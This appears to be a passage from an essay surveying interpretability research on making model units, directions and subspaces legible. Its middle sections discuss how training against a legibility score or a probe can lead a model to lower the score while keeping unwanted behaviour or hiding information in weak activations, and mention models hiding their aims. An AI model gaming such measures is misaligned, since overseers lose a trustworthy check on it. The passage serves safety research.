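This method produces nearly perpendicular directions. In a stream with *d* coordinates, any two overlap by at most 2/√*d* + 1/*d*, or about 0.045 for the 2,048 coordinates of the larger model. The method sets the directions, and training gives them meanings. Mack and colleagues report that the resulting features detected concepts at least as well as those from sparse autoencoders trained on dense models, with less absorption and better control over the output.

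The MLP layers receive only what passes through this step, so there is less doubt that the model uses the features. But most of the features are directions that combine all the stream's coordinates, so the ParityTransformer is evidence that legible features are practical, not that legible units are.

Some methods that target units or individual coordinates require even smaller tradeoffs. One is the design by Mankash and colleagues, but the evidence that its coordinates are legible comes mostly from their strongest activations. No large model yet has thoroughly legible units obtained with such small tradeoffs, though each has been achieved separately.

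### Whether legibility survives scale

Gao and colleagues consider it infeasible to train a weight-sparse model that would match the most capable systems, or to use their method to interpret such a system fully. The computation required is one obstacle, but legibility also becomes harder to maintain. Training on more text improved their models' predictions but generally made the circuits larger. In circuits for more complex tasks, concepts were often spread over several nodes that also had other functions.

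The researchers expect explanations of complex behaviour in more capable models to be extremely large, even if the method still works. They also accept that such models may perform some tasks in ways that have no simple description. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim could not explain most of the nonzero weights even in small weight-sparse models.

Gao and colleagues therefore propose to build legible models for research, up to the ability of GPT-3, OpenAI's language model from 2020. If sparse and dense models learn similar circuits, studying small legible models could show researchers what to look for in large ordinary ones. Some evidence suggests the circuits are similar. The same tokens tend to be hard for both kinds of model to predict, with a correlation about as strong as that between two dense models trained from different random seeds. Dense models also made the mistake on long nested lists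 that the researchers predicted from the bracket-counting circuit. But two models can make the same mistakes for different reasons, so these results do not establish that their circuits match.

Another proposal is to connect a legible model to a large ordinary one only for a narrow but important kind of behaviour, such as deception or refusing requests. This would take less work than explaining everything the large model does. The legible model would then be a tool for interpreting ordinary models, and its value would depend on how accurately researchers could translate between the two.

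### From legible units to oversight

In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, Leo Gao compares understanding a model's internals to using a debugger, which lets a programmer watch a program run instead of guessing from its output. This would help most when different explanations predict the same behaviour, as when a model might be hiding its aims. Gao also argues that a safety method is more likely to keep working on future models, or at least to give warning before it fails, if developers know why it works.

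Legible units provide only part of this understanding, because a person could read every unit correctly and still miss how the model combines them. To predict the bracket-counting circuit's errors on long lists, for example, researchers had to know how the model calculated nesting depth, as well as which channel tracked it.

A commenter on Gao's essay objects more generally that answering a question about a model with certainty requires ruling out hidden structure elsewhere that could change the answer. That is more detail than a person can track. Some components also compensate when researchers remove others, which makes even approximate explanations hard to check. Gao acknowledges that full understanding may be impossible and that every current method scores zero on the strictest tests available.

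*Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* describes the move by Nanda's team at DeepMind away from trying to reverse-engineer whole models. The team now chooses methods by how well they perform on measurable tasks related to safety in current models. By this standard, developers would need evidence that a legible model helps people catch problems, and a high share of nameable units would not be enough.

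### Optimising a legibility score

If developers train a model to increase a measure of legibility, its score can rise without the model becoming easier to understand. Suppose two features, A and B, never occur together, and a unit has an activation of 1 for either. A score based on the strongest activations would count the unit as mixed. Training could lower its activation for B to 0.1, so that all the strongest activations come from A and the score becomes perfect. Later layers could still distinguish 0, 0.1 and 1, so the unit would carry as much information about B as before.

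Information can also move to parts of a model that the score does not cover. If the score covers only MLP neurons, for example, a feature could move to the attention layers or to a direction in the residual stream. SoLU models and concept bottlenecks offer some evidence that weak activations can carry information that a unit's apparent meaning leaves out. Neither was trained on a general legibility score, so this evidence does not show how severe the problem would be in a model that was.

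The closest evidence on training against an internal measure comes from *Intentionally designing the future of AI* (2026) by Goodfire, a company that uses interpretability to guide training. It gives the example of training a model on mathematics written in the style of a pirate. Developers who want the model to learn only the mathematics might remove the "pirate" direction from each gradient update. This eventually fails because training on the data still rewards the style, so the model learns to represent it another way.

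A related method uses a probe, a simple classifier that detects a property from a model's activations. If training directly rewards a model for lowering a probe's score, the model may learn to lower the score while keeping the unwanted behaviour. To reduce false statements, Goodfire instead ran the probe on a frozen copy of the model and used the probe's score as a reward. The company reports that this kept working over billions of tokens of training, and that the probe could still detect false statements in the trained model.

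Freezing the copy probably helps because the model being trained cannot raise its reward just by rearranging its own activations. It has to change what it writes, although it could still learn to write false statements that the frozen copy misses. The result is encouraging for probes, but it does not carry over easily to legible units, because training for legible units is meant to change the model's own activations.

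One objection is that developers need interpretability as an independent test. In the discussion *goodfire and training on interpretability* (2026), a commenter argues that training pressure will move into the parts of a model that nobody understands. Goodfire suggests training with one set of interpretability methods and testing with another. This would help only if the methods fail in different ways, since two scores based on strong activations could miss the same weak ones.

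Nanda supports research on this kind of training but does not know whether developers should use it on their most capable models. He points out that all training, including ordinary training on a model's behaviour, optimises an imperfect measure. He expects a fixed probe to do limited damage, because researchers could probably train a new one afterwards. He worries more about regularly retraining the probe during training, because the model might learn representations that no simple probe can read. He describes these views as intuitions that need testing.

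Weight sparsity carries less of this risk than a legibility score in the training loss, because it limits a model's connections without rewarding units for appearing to have one meaning. The risk returns if developers repeatedly choose designs by their scores, as Leo Gao proposes to do with better measures. This puts less pressure on the score than training on it directly, but it could still favour designs that score well only because of what the measure misses. A useful experiment would be to train otherwise identical models with and without a legibility score in the loss, then compare how much information about other features their weak activations contain.

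### Units, directions and curves

Researchers also disagree about whether units are the right thing to make legible. Arora and colleagues, at the research organisation Transluce and Stanford University, recommend making full use of ordinary neurons before turning to learned features. They suggest that the gated activation functions and mixtures of experts in newer architectures may already make neuron activity sparser, which might give developers more usable neurons without training for them. Mack and colleagues prefer to make directions legible, and they fix these directions before training so that a model can have many more features than coordinates.

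Other researchers look for subspaces, which are groups of directions that together represent one variable. A 2024 method by Geiger and others learns a rotation of a layer's activations and swaps part of the rotated vector between two inputs. If the output changes as expected, that part probably represents the variable. The method does not require individual units to have a meaning.

Goodfire goes further and argues that many representations are curved, so straight directions may describe them poorly. Its researchers Dan Balsam and Tom McGrath discuss the company's shift from sparse autoencoders to studying this curved geometry in *Don't Fight Backprop* (2026), an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution.

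For example, Prieto and colleagues found a circle of months in their toy models. Suppose a model places the months 30 degrees apart, with January at 0 degrees, and uses one unit for each of the circle's two coordinates. The first unit's activation is cos 30° ≈ 0.87 for both February and December, so its activation alone does not distinguish them, but the two units together identify every month. Giving each month its own unit would make individual months easier to read, but the activations would no longer show which months are close together.
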